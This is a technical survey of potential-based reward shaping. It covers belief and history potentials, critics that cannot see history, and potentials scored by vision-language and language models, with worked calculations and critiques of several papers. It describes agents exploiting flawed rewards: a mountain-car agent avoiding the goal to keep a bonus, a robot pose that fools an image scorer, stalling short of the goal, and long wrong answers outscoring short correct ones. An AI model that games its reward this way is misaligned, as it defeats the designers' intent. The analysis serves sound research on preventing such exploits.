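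Beliefs are another way to summarise a history. In a partly observed task the agent cannot see the whole state, so it keeps a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, define the potential as a function of this belief. The potential can be the average potential of the possible states, a measure of how certain the agent is, or a designer's ranking of some beliefs above others. The shaping reward is γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the step.

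The 2013 paper only sketches the proof of invariance, and Forbes and colleagues credit the same four researchers with the full extension in 2016. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of agents that search for the source of a smell, briefly argues that adding any function of the belief to the values of all actions leaves the best action unchanged. The agent already uses the belief to make its decisions, so condition 5 holds as well.

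Eck and colleagues tested their method on agents that plan by looking a few steps ahead. In their task, RockSample, an agent on a grid can check rocks of unknown quality. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. With a short lookahead, the unshaped planner tended to take the guaranteed 10 for leaving. A potential that favoured being certain about the rocks before leaving raised the base reward substantially, and no potential did significantly worse than planning without shaping.

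Shaping changes the planner's decisions here because a k-step lookahead stops the sum early, leaving the term γ^kΦ(b_k). This term helps the planner by standing in for the rewards beyond the horizon, though a leftover boundary term would be a fault in an episode's return. The guarantee applies to plans that optimise the whole future. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) bounds the loss from stopping at k steps by 2γ^k(φ + rγ/(1 − γ)), where φ and r are the largest absolute values of the potential and the base reward. With γ = 0.9, φ = 1.5 and r = 1, the bound is about 2.6 for 20 steps and 0.11 for 50, in a task where the highest possible return is 10.

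### Recording progress in the state

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, prove invariance differently, by changing what counts as the state. They train a network to predict whether the actions in a stretch of play match a written instruction, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The network's input is the instruction and the fraction of steps on which the player took each action. The potential is the network's probability that the actions match the instruction minus its probability that they do not, so it lies between −1 and 1.

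In their proof, Goyal and colleagues extend each state with the number of times the agent has taken each action. These counts don't affect the transitions or the base reward, so a policy that was optimal in the original problem is still optimal in the enlarged one if it ignores them. The potential now depends only on the enlarged state, so the 1999 theorem applies without extension. They note that the shaped problem may also have optimal policies that use the counts.

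The proof needs counts of each action because the current fractions and the next action do not determine the new fractions. If half of the agent's actions so far were "left", another "left" raises that fraction to 2/3 when the agent has already taken two actions, but only to 51/101 when it has taken 100.

Adding to the state whatever history the potential uses turns any history-dependent potential into an ordinary one. Ng and colleagues did this in 1999 when they added the flags collected so far to the state, and reward machines do it with a small automaton. The number of states grows with the amount of history recorded. Recording how many of five ordered subgoals are complete multiplies the number of states by six. Counts of the 18 actions in an Atari game can take about 10^20 different values after a hundred steps, which is far too many for a table.

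Goyal and colleagues tested their method on 15 tasks in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, each of which paid 1 for reaching a particular place. After 500,000 steps, agents with the instruction had completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 without it. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in one, where the network's outputs matched the instructions poorly. But Goyal and colleagues do not mention giving the agent the action counts, and if it saw only the game, it could not see the full state of the problem their theorem describes. The instructions were mostly helpful, so a bias towards following them would also have increased the number of completed episodes.

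### A critic that cannot see the history

The gap appears in the last equation of Okudo and Yamada's proof, which equates the shaped value of an action in a state with the base value minus a potential that depends on the whole history. That potential can differ between visits to the same state, but a critic with one entry for each state and action can't store a separate value for each visit.

This example is an original calculation, not from these papers. Let γ = 1. From state S, action L gives a base reward of 0 and action R gives 0.1. Both lead to state M, where the only action gives 1 and ends the episode, so R is better by 0.1. The potential at M is 1 if the agent took L and 0 if it took R. The potential is 0 at S and at the end.

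Taking L in S gives a shaped reward of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the next step, from M, gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. With R, the two steps give 0.1 and 1. The full returns are 1 for L and 1.1 for R, the same as in the base task.

Now suppose the critic bootstraps after one step and sees only that the agent is in M. If p is the share of visits to M that came by L, the critic's estimate for M settles at the average of what follows:

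p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

Its targets at S are therefore 1 + (1 − p) = 2 − p for L and 0.1 + (1 − p) = 1.1 − p for R.

| How the agent learns values | L | R | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| From full returns | 1 | 1.1 | R |
| One-step bootstrapping, critic sees M only | 2 − p | 1.1 − p | L |
| One-step bootstrapping, critic sees M and the previous action | 1 | 1.1 | R |

L leads by 0.9 for every value of p, so more exploration does not help. The critic spreads the later deduction over both actions, so L keeps its full credit of 1 and the potential works like a bonus for taking L.

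The mistake would probably not show up in a training log. Once the agent has settled on L, p is close to 1, and the critic's estimate for L is close to 1, which is the return the agent receives. Only the estimate for R is wrong, at about 0.1 instead of 1.1, and the agent rarely takes R.

Many agents blend the one-step target with longer returns, using a parameter λ that runs from 0 (one step only) to 1 (the full return). In the example, the lead of L becomes 0.9 − λ, so the agent learns the correct action, R, only if λ is above 0.9. If the deduction comes k steps after the agent enters M, and the critic can't distinguish the two histories in between, the lead is 0.9 − λ^k. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the agent still prefers R when k is 1 or 2, but prefers L when k is 3 or more. When the agent keeps a subgoal count until the end of a long episode, k is far above 3.

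### A potential over everything the agent has experienced

Lidayan and colleagues extend the history to everything the agent has seen since training began, across all episodes. They model learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent knows only how likely each possible task is. The state consists of the current situation and the complete record of states, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm chooses actions based on that record, so it is a policy in this larger problem.

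In their illustration, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that it can eat for a guaranteed reward of 21. A nearby bush is a better food source in 10 per cent of cases, but crawling there to find out reduces its reward by 5. The best learning algorithm weighs that loss against what the caterpillar could gain from knowing.

The value of such a state has two parts, and a potential can express either. The value of opportunity is how good the agent's current position is, judged by what it knew at the start. The value of information is how much the agent's experience since then raises the return it can expect. The value of information stays at zero for an agent watching a television that shows random pictures, however surprising each picture is.

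Kim et al. (2015) had already used potentials in this setting in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, but Lidayan and colleagues say that Kim et al. did not prove the theorem still holds there. The proof needs care because the record includes rewards, so an added reward could change the state. Lidayan and colleagues avoid this by leaving shaping rewards out of the record.

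Their exact result is that shaping in difference form over the whole record never changes which learning algorithms are best, and that no other form guarantees this for every problem. To prove the second claim, they suppose that a bonus exceeds the difference form by Δ on some transition. They then construct a task in which the agent can choose between that transition and another action that is better by Δ/2. The bonus makes the worse choice look better by Δ/2.

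This result suits meta-learning, in which an outer training process improves a learning algorithm by running it on many tasks. The outer process receives the shaping rewards, and the inner agent sees only the base reward. In one test, the inner agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, which paid with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever machine paid first. Shaping helped the outer process find good strategies sooner, and it still reached the best one. When it received the same number directly as a bonus, it produced an agent that stayed too long with the first machine to pay, even when that was the poor one. The inner agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, so it could keep track of the history that the potential depended on.

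The result for ordinary training is only approximate. Forbes and colleagues adjust the last potential of each episode to keep the guarantee exact. Lidayan and colleagues argue that this is wrong for a potential that measures knowledge, because what the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. If the potential carries over, the final boundary term, γ^NΦ(h_(t+N)) for an episode of N steps that begins with history h_t, stays in the return and depends on what the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the harm eventually disappears if the potential is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must level off, so for any ε there is a point in training after which it rises by less than ε in total. From then on, further rises add at least zero and less than ε to any policy's return, so a policy that is best for the shaped return is within ε of the best base return.

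The theorem does not specify when that point comes, and until then the shaping can favour worse policies. In a large environment, a count of distinct states visited may keep rising through an entire training run.

In an experiment with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, the potential is the number of different levers tried so far, and γ = 0.9. After k levers, pulling an old one gives a shaping reward of −0.1k, and pulling a new one gives 0.9(k + 1) − k = 0.9 − 0.1k. A new lever therefore gives 0.9 more immediately, but the higher count lowers the shaping reward by 0.1 at every later step, which also totals 0.9 after discounting. The task has only one state, so a critic given only the state cannot predict the later reductions, and the 0.9 acts as an exploration bonus. The agent can receive it at most 100 times. Over 32 runs, agents with this shaping tried more levers than unshaped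 agents and still settled on the right one.

The proof also requires every episode to have the same length. In the earlier example, the agent is six steps from a goal worth 1 and next to a hazard that ends the episode with −1. If the potential has levelled off at Φ and γ = 0.9, going to the goal returns 0.59 − 0.469Φ and stepping into the hazard returns −1 − 0.1Φ. Stepping into the hazard therefore returns more once Φ is above about 4.3, and a potential that counts visited states soon gets that high. Adding all the shaping rewards that the missing steps would have brought to the last step of a short episode fixes this.

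Lidayan and colleagues also tested this kind of potential on mountain car, where the reward is −1 for each step until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley got the car higher early on, but the agent eventually avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a state potential did not lead the agent to avoid the goal, but it did not help either, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. They then used the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, as the potential, which does not penalise rolling back. Over ten runs, this agent reached the goal sooner than the others and did not exploit the shaping.

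### What a designer can do

The most direct fix is to add whatever the potential depends on, such as the number of subgoals reached, to the agent's observation. A smaller addition is often enough for the critic. When the final potential is zero, the shaped value of a state is its base value minus the current potential, so the critic can represent it with the current value of Φ as its only extra input. For the instruction-following agent, that adds one number instead of 18 counts.

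In an actor-critic agent, only the critic needs this input. If V is the base value and the critic is accurate, the signal that trains the actor is

r + γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(h′)] − [V(s) − Φ(h)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where h′ is the history after the step. The potential drops out, so the designer can deploy the actor without any record of the history. An agent that picks actions by comparing the critic's values has to receive the extra input after training too.

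If it is unclear which part of the history matters, the designer can give the critic a memory, such as a recurrent network. The critic then has to learn what to remember, and wherever it forgets, it goes back to averaging over histories. An agent that writes text doesn't need this memory if its state is all the text so far.

If the agent learns from full returns, the critic doesn't need to see the history, because the potential at each visit is already subtracted from the return that follows. But this makes the returns noisier. If the potential at a state is 0 on half the visits and 1 on the other half, the returns from that state vary by an extra 0.5 or so around their average. Even with no other noise, the agent would need to try each of two actions at least 50 times to detect an advantage of 0.1 between them. The noise also averages out only if the agent's choice of action is unrelated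 to the history that led to the state. This is true of a fixed policy that sees only the state, but not of a batch that mixes data from different stages of training.

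## Do potentials scored by language and vision-language models keep the guarantee?

A potential assigns a number to each situation, and a large pretrained model can supply that number. A vision-language model can judge from a picture of a robot arm how close a drawer is to being open, and a language model can judge how promising a half-finished proof is, so the designer doesn't need a formula for progress. Many of these judgements are wrong, but the 1999 theorem allows any potential, so wrong scores alone can only slow the agent's learning. When designers lose the guarantee, the cause is how their code collects and uses the scores.

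### Two ways to get a number from a model

In the direct design, the model scores each state from an image or a description, and that score is used as Φ. In the indirect design, the model only picks which of two states is closer to the goal. A small neural network learns from many such choices to give each state a number consistent with them, and that number is used as Φ.

A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random, so it may rate the same image 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next, and a hosted model can also change when its provider updates it. In the indirect design, this randomness affects only the comparisons from which the network learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses the indirect design. One of its two models answers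 at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness, but the potential gives the same value for the same input until the network is next updated.

The indirect design also needs far fewer model calls. Müller and Kudenko train for a million steps and request 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 in total, while scoring every state directly would take about a million calls. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, in which scores requested directly from language models missed distinctions that matter in complex environments, and rewards learned from the models' preferences worked best.

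### Random scores

Suppose the direct design gives each state scores that vary around an average with standard deviation σ. If the program scores each state once, on arrival, and subtracts the same stored score on departure, the middle terms cancel exactly, however wrong or random the scores are. Only the starting state's score remains, and it is fixed before the agent acts. The critic has no access to the random part of a score, but this does no harm as long as the distribution of scores depends only on the state, because every action that leads to a state then earns the same score there on average.

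If the program scores the state again on departure, the two scores no longer cancel exactly. An arrival score of 0.7 and a departure score of 0.6 leave 0.1 in the return, and on another visit the difference may be negative. If the errors are independent and both scores have the same average, these differences average to zero, so the expected return still ranks policies correctly. But they add noise to each return. In a long episode, the noise from shaping has standard deviation σ√((1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²)), which is about 3.1σ for γ = 0.9 and 10σ for γ = 0.99, compared with σ when scores are stored. At γ = 0.99, an agent that learns from full returns therefore needs about 100 times as many episodes to average out the shaping noise as it would with stored scores. Storing scores doesn't help a critic that bootstraps after one step, because each reward contains two separate errors either way.

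The problem is more serious when the average arrival and departure scores differ. The prompt that the program sends after a step often contains more than the state, such as the action the agent has just taken or the question "was progress made?", while the prompt for the departure score may contain only the state. A model told that the robot has just pulled the handle may rate the same picture higher. Let b be the amount by which the average arrival score exceeds the average departure score. The shaping reward for each step that does not end the episode is then γb higher on average.

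In the waiting example, a waiting step now earns −0.15 + 0.9b. Finishing still earns −0.5, because the code sets the terminal potential to zero without querying the model.

| Behaviour | Base return | Shaped, b = 0 | Shaped, b = 0.05 | Shaped, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.555 | −0.42 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −1.5 | −1.05 | 0.3 |

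For a goal worth 1, delay becomes optimal once b exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, whatever the potential of the state. This threshold is 1/9, or about 0.111, when γ = 0.9, and about 0.0101 when γ = 0.99. If the model scores states from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a change of wording that raises the average score by slightly more than 0.01 is enough to keep the agent from finishing.

A negative b penalizes the agent at every step, which encourages it to end the episode early. In the earlier example, where the agent is six steps from a goal worth 1 and next to a hazard worth −1, it would choose the hazard once arrival scores averaged about 0.43 below departure scores.

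Storing the arrival score removes the extra γb, but if the arrival prompt includes the last action, the potential still depends on that action. A critic that receives only the state can then rank actions wrongly, as the previous section showed. Using a single prompt that includes only the current state avoids both errors.

### Fooling the scorer

An agent may find a state that the model rates highly for the wrong reason, such as a pose in which the gripper hides a closed drawer from the camera. Suppose this pose has a potential of 0.9 and earns no base reward. The agent starts in a state with potential 0.2, and γ = 0.9. Moving into the pose earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.61, and each further step in it earns 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. If the agent stays forever, these later steps add up to −0.81 when discounted to the start, so the total shaping reward is 0.61 − 0.81 = −0.2.

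Any other agent that earns no base reward, such as one that never leaves its starting state, also gets −0.2. Fooling the scorer therefore gains the agent nothing in the end, provided that all five conditions hold. If the program gave the score itself as reward at every step, the same pose would earn 9. The agent may still waste many episodes in the pose, because the 0.61 looks like progress until the critic learns about the later losses.

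### Image comparisons as a potential

Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, builds on RL-VLM-F, which also trains a network on a vision-language model's comparisons of images but uses the network's output directly as reward.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without shaping while the program saves camera images. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of images and sends each pair to a vision-language model with a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.

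A small image network learns a number r for each image. Training models the probability that image 1 is preferred to image 2 as e^(r_1)/(e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)), so a larger gap in r means a more reliable preference. The sigmoid function maps r to a value between 0 and 1, and the potential is 0.9 times that value. Terminal states have potential zero. After each network update, the program recomputes all the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

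The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so a step that reaches the goal and ends the episode gives a reward of at least 0.1. The guarantee does not require this reward to be positive, as the waiting example shows, but a positive reward makes the goal easier to learn.

The tests used two simulated environments. In Meta-World, a robot arm at a table had to press a button or open a window, drawer or door. In Franka Kitchen, an arm had to open a microwave, flip a light switch or turn a burner knob in a kitchen full of other objects. The base reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise.

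Müller and Kudenko used the 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 for Meta-World and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for the kitchen. Both models are small enough to run on a single GPU. The comparison included an unshaped agent, an agent with a hand-written reward for approaching and moving the object, and an agent that received the base reward plus the raw output of RL-VLM-F. All agents used γ = 0.99, with five runs per task, and were scored by discounted base return.

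They checked the models' comparisons of 10,000 ordered pairs of images per task against the true distances in the simulator. Always choosing the same position in the pair would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Network as potential | Network output as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster than the hand-written reward | Interferes with learning |
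| Open window | 54.7% | Faster than no shaping | Similar gain |
| Open drawer, open door | 47.7%, 48.5% | Slightly better than no shaping | Falls below no shaping |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster than no shaping | Similar gain |
| Turn burner knob | 70.2% | Faster than no shaping | Interferes with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster than no shaping | Interferes with learning |

The potential helped on every task, though learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable than in Meta-World. The accuracy of the comparisons did not predict where the raw output would hurt learning. The raw output interfered with learning to turn the burner knob, where 70 per cent of the comparisons were correct, but helped with the window task, where 55 per cent were.

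The network's raw output, used as a reward, can mislead an agent even when the goal gives a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the network rates one useless pose 0.95 and everything else 0.1. With γ = 0.99, holding the pose forever is worth 95. Moving to a goal 50 steps away gives 0.1 per step on the way and 1.1 per step afterwards, about 70 in total after discounting, so the agent prefers the pose. If the output is used as a potential instead, the pose is worth 0 and the goal about 60, minus the same constant in both cases, so the agent prefers the goal.

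The learning curves alone can't distinguish this from slower learning. The unshaped agent's replay buffer was also five times as large as the shaped agent's, so shaping was not the only difference between them.

Ovis2 chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of the Meta-World comparisons, whichever image came second. Because the program draws the pairs in random order, this bias weakens the signal without favouring either image. If the model picks the better of two particular images 59.4 per cent of the time, the best fit is a gap of ln(0.594/0.406) = 0.38 in r, or at most about 0.085 in potential. Müller and Kudenko tried a training loss designed for noisy labels, but it made little difference. Five comparisons per round were too few, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

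The most informative experiment replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the right answers and flipped a chosen share of them. On the door task, with 20 runs at each accuracy level, agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, and the gains were clear from 60 per cent accuracy upwards. When every answer was wrong, the potential was highest far from the goal. These agents started out worse than unshaped agents but still learned to open the door and eventually outperformed them.

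The original experiments on the 2015 advice method did not include this kind of misleading test. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even wrong shaping can make exploration more efficient. This may be because a positive potential acts roughly like a positive starting estimate in the critic, which makes untried actions look better than actions that have earned no reward.

### VLM-PBRS against the five conditions

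The shaping formula uses the agent's own γ, and the current image exists before the agent acts, so conditions 1 and 4 hold.

Condition 2 holds because the program relabels every stored reward by recomputing both potential terms, which is the safe practice described earlier. Müller and Kudenko instead justify their changing potential with the 2012 theorem of Devlin and Kudenko, but that theorem concerns potential terms computed step by step as the agent moves. The potential changes about 250 times in a run, and they acknowledge that this may hinder convergence.

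Condition 3 is less straightforward. Müller and Kudenko follow Grześ and set terminal potentials to zero, but episodes in these tasks do not end when the agent reaches the goal. They always run to a time limit, which is 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in the kitchen. A potential of zero at the time limit is therefore correct only if the critic does not bootstrap past that limit.

A mismatch would do little harm here. The error on the last step is at most 0.89, and after bootstrapping it shifts the value of a typical state by at most about 0.18 with the longer limit and 0.32 with the shorter one, while an agent that stays at the goal collects almost 100 in reward. The same mismatch could easily matter in a task that gave a single reward of 1 and then ended.

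Condition 5 does not require a single image to determine the state. From a fixed camera, a gripper touching a handle may look the same as one just in front of it, and Müller and Kudenko note that this loss of information can make it impossible for the model to answer correctly. The potential is then the same for both states, which makes it cruder, but it is still a function of the state.

The condition requires the critic's input to determine the image. In the kitchen environment it does, because the input includes the robot's joints and all the objects. The Meta-World input gives the positions of the hand and the objects but not the arm's joints. If the elbow can take two poses for the same hand position, the same input could correspond to different images. Any difference in potential should be small, since the network learns from comparisons about the object and the gripper.

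Policy invariance therefore holds between network updates, as long as the code treats time limits consistently. Müller and Kudenko also argue that poor labels make learning less efficient but do not risk worsening the learned policy. That is true only if training continues until the agent converges.

### Progress functions written as code

A language model can also write the potential as a program. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o do this once, before training. GPT-4o writes only a measure of progress, not the whole reward function as in the experiments described earlier. A fixed formula then turns this measure into a shaping reward in difference form and adds a bonus for success.

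GPT-4o receives a description of the environment as Python classes. It divides the task into subtasks such as "grasp object" and writes a function that determines the current subtask from the state. It then writes a progress function, which should return the number of completed subtasks plus the fraction of the current one completed. The agent also receives a numerical encoding of the current subtask's description.

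In tests with five runs per task on Meta-World and ManiSkill, two sets of simulated robot tasks, this method nearly always beat two earlier ways of using language models. It succeeded almost every time at picking an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues print one of the generated functions, for picking up an object and placing it at a goal, and it contains a mistake. Progress rises from 0 to 1 as the hand approaches the object, passes 1 during the grasp, and climbs towards 3 as the hand carries the object to the goal. When the task is complete, the function returns 1, although the instructions in the prompt imply 4, so completing the task lowers the potential by almost 2.

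If the agent received this number as reward at every step, it would collect more reward by holding the object just short of the goal than by completing the task. Zhang and colleagues used the progress function directly as reward on Meta-World tasks. The reward per episode kept rising, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. A function like the printed one could produce this result. In difference form, the shaping reward subtracts the high potential when the agent leaves the state, so the mistake does not change which policy is best, provided the other conditions hold.

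The condition that the final state has zero potential may not hold. Zhang and colleagues reproduce the 1999 theorem and its proof, but their reward formula does not enforce this condition. Suppose success ends the episode and pays 1, the final state has a potential of 1, γ = 0.99, and the critic counts nothing after the time limit. From a state with Φ = 2.9, completing the task yields 1 + 0.99 × 1 − 2.9 = −0.91. Holding the object there until the limit, k steps away, yields 0.99^k × 2.9 − 2.9. This is higher for every k up to 37, so in the last 37 steps the agent gets a higher return by not completing the task. With a final potential of zero, completing would be better, yielding −1.9 compared with −2.9 for holding.

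If the critic bootstraps past the time limit, the agent no longer gains by holding the object, even with the formula as printed. A successful episode still ends with an extra reward of 0.99, which only enlarges the success bonus. So whether the method keeps the guarantee depends on how the training program handles time limits.

The experiments use γ = 0.99 with one learning algorithm and 0.8 with another, so the shaping code has to use the matching value. The generated function also uses the object's initial position, which varies between episodes and is not among the listed Meta-World observations. The potentials still cancel, but the critic does not receive all the information they depend on. Adding the initial position to the agent's input would fix this.

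Language models can also supply more general background knowledge for a potential. Müller and Kudenko describe a 2025 method of this kind by Fuxiang Zhang and others, which uses hand-written code to translate the environment's states and actions into text. How the theorem applies depends on what the text contains. If it describes only the current state, and the model's output is fixed, the result is an ordinary state potential. If it also describes the action the agent is considering, the potential is action-dependent, and the agent has to add the potential back when choosing an action, as with the advice potentials. If it describes the previous action, the critic needs that action as an input.

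### When the agent is a language model

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each chosen token is added to that text. A score of the unfinished text is therefore a state potential, even though it depends on the whole history. A critic given the same text has all the information the potential depends on.

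Most of this training rewards only the finished answer and does not discount rewards. The shaping rewards for one answer then add up to the final potential minus the potential of the prompt. If the final potential is zero, every answer to the same prompt receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(prompt).

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the update unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give the same update as rewards of 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. When GRPO uses one reward for the whole answer, correct potential-based shaping only adds such a constant, so it has no effect. It can help only if the learner gives separate credit to individual tokens or steps, for example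 through a critic that bootstraps. If adding a score to the reward improves a model trained with GRPO on whole-answer rewards, the score cannot have been a per-prompt constant.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims both policy invariance and better performance. The usual reward comes from a model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Chu's method, MeRLa, adds 0.3 times a second score, from a small network that reads the prompt and the complete answer. The network first trains on 64 auxiliary tasks to score preferred answers above rejected ones and to spread the rewards out. A penalty is meant to keep its score close to difference form. With GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding this score raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent.

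Chu only sketches the proof of invariance, and wrongly treats the potential of the terminal state as independent of the policy. Chu argues that the shaping terms cancel except for the potentials of the initial and terminal states, but the terminal state is the answer that the policy generates. Suppose two answers to a prompt have base rewards of 1 and 0.9, and final potentials of 0 and 0.5. With the shaping weight of 0.3, their total rewards are 1 and 1.05, so training favours the worse answer.

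The penalty also cannot enforce invariance as Chu defines it. Any score of a finished answer can be written in the required form by setting the potential to zero for the prompt and all unfinished text, and letting the finished answer's potential account for the whole score. A small penalty is therefore not evidence of invariance unless the final potential must be zero. The training objective works against invariance because it teaches the network to score two answers to the same prompt differently, whereas invariance under full returns requires equal scores.

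The reported gains may be real, since the extra score acts as a second reward model and may correct mistakes in the first. But a per-prompt constant could not have produced these gains with GRPO. Chu acknowledges as a limitation that the guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero. Elsewhere, Chu argues that invariance means shaping cannot reduce expected performance, but shaping that preserves the optimal policy can still slow learning.

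*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a better basis for the same claim. Its agent tries to recover the text prompt behind a generated image by writing a candidate prompt token by token. The base reward comes at the end and measures how similar an image generated from the candidate is to the target. The potential is the similarity between the unfinished prompt and the target image according to CLIP, a pair of networks that place text and images in a common space. The networks are fixed, so the scores are repeatable. The shaping formula includes γ, and the reward at the last step is the base reward minus the current potential, which makes the final potential zero. Training uses proximal policy optimisation with a critic, so rewards for single tokens can affect what the agent learns. Li and colleagues report faster convergence with the shaping.

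One detail in the printed formulas would break condition 4. Li and colleagues define the state at step t as the tokens before step t, but compute its potential from text that includes the token the agent chooses at step t. If the code did the same, shaping would subtract more from the value of a better token. For example, if one token raises the similarity from 0.2 to 0.3 and another leaves it at 0.2, shaping would subtract 0.3 from the value of the first and 0.2 from the second. This may be only a notation error, and scoring the text before the agent chooses the token avoids the problem.

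### Papers that limit or decline the claim

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate how much text a language model still has to write. Each token gets a reward of −(1 − γ), so with m tokens left the discounted return is −(1 − γ^m), which is close to −1 when much text remains and close to 0 near the end. They propose using this estimate as a potential, set to zero at the end of the text. A token that brings the answer closer to its end then earns a positive shaping reward, but all answers to a prompt receive the same total shaping reward. A direct penalty on length changes which answers are best.

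Their claim requires the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the agent's return, and the potential to stay fixed while the policy trains. The first condition matters because language-model training often doesn't discount. Suppose the shaping code uses γ = 0.999, the return uses no discount, and the network predicts the remaining length correctly. Each intermediate state with m tokens remaining then adds an extra 0.001 × (1 − 0.999^m) to the return. The total is about 0.02 for an answer of 200 tokens and 1.14 for one of 2,000. If a correct answer earns 1, the model would earn more for a long wrong answer than for a short correct one, even though the shaping reward was meant to signal progress towards the end.

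The second condition is stricter than necessary. Zhang and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy, and they recommend freezing it. The potentials would also cancel if the network were updated only between batches, so that each answer uses one version. But freezing is simpler, and it means the critic doesn't have to track a changing potential. Zhang and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning with the potential, so its effect on training is unknown.

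In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) decline to claim policy invariance. They train language models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies mathematical proofs. A proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and the checker reports which tactics contain errors. If the proof is valid, every tactic scores 1. Otherwise, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1. The training program subtracts the average success rate for that theorem from each score and adds the result to the GRPO signal at the tactic's first token.

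On MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, the starting model solved 56.7 per cent with 64 attempts per problem. Training on success alone raised this to 57.9 per cent, and adding the tactic scores raised it to 59.2 per cent. On ProofNet, another problem set, all three versions solved about 19 per cent.

According to Kim and Yun, a proper potential would equal the probability that the model can complete the current partial proof, which rises as correct steps accumulate and drops to zero at the first error. They do not have this probability, so they use it to guide the design of the scores, not to prove optimality.

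They also show that, without discounting, any sequence of step rewards can be written as differences of a potential. The construction sets the potential to zero at the end of a finished proof and works backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the difference equals the reward. The algebra is correct, but the guarantee requires a starting potential that is fixed before the agent acts, and here it depends on what the model writes later. A failed proof with scores of −0.05, −0.05 and −0.1 gives the starting state a potential of 0.2, while a valid proof of the same theorem with three tactics gives it −3. The same construction would turn the bonus for riding towards the goal into a "potential" for each finished bicycle ride.

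If the program added the scores up as a return, a valid proof with ten tactics would earn 10 and a valid proof of the same theorem with three would earn 3. Kim and Yun instead apply each score only to its own tactic. They also tested credit based on returns, which made training less stable and lowered the share of MiniF2F problems solved from 59.2 to 57.5 per cent.

Crediting each step with only its own reward would break the guarantee, even with a true potential. Suppose a scorer overrates one partial proof by 0.3. The tactic that leads to it receives 0.3 too much, and the next tactic receives 0.3 too little. A full return also credits the first tactic with all later rewards, so the two errors cancel. If each tactic receives only its own reward, the first keeps the extra 0.3, and the model learns to write steps that the scorer overrates.

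## Can an arbitrary bonus be converted into a safe one?

Designers often start with a bonus that has no potential behind it, such as a reward for exploring or expert advice stated as a reward. Four published methods accept such a bonus and reportedly preserve policy invariance. One keeps the bonus out of the reward and gradually reduces its influence on the agent's choices. Two add the bonus to the reward and later subtract it, and the fourth adjusts each bonus using the critic's estimates. The evidence is mixed on whether the bonus remains useful afterwards.

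### Why novelty bonuses need correcting

An intrinsic reward is a bonus the agent generates itself, usually for novelty or surprise. When a task's rewards are sparse, it encourages the agent to explore before it has earned any of them. A simple version counts visits and shrinks the bonus each time the agent returns to a state. In larger environments, where the agent rarely sees the same state twice, the bonus is often the prediction error of a neural network trained alongside the agent. In random network distillation (RND), this network learns to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. It does this well for familiar states and badly for new ones, so the error measures novelty.

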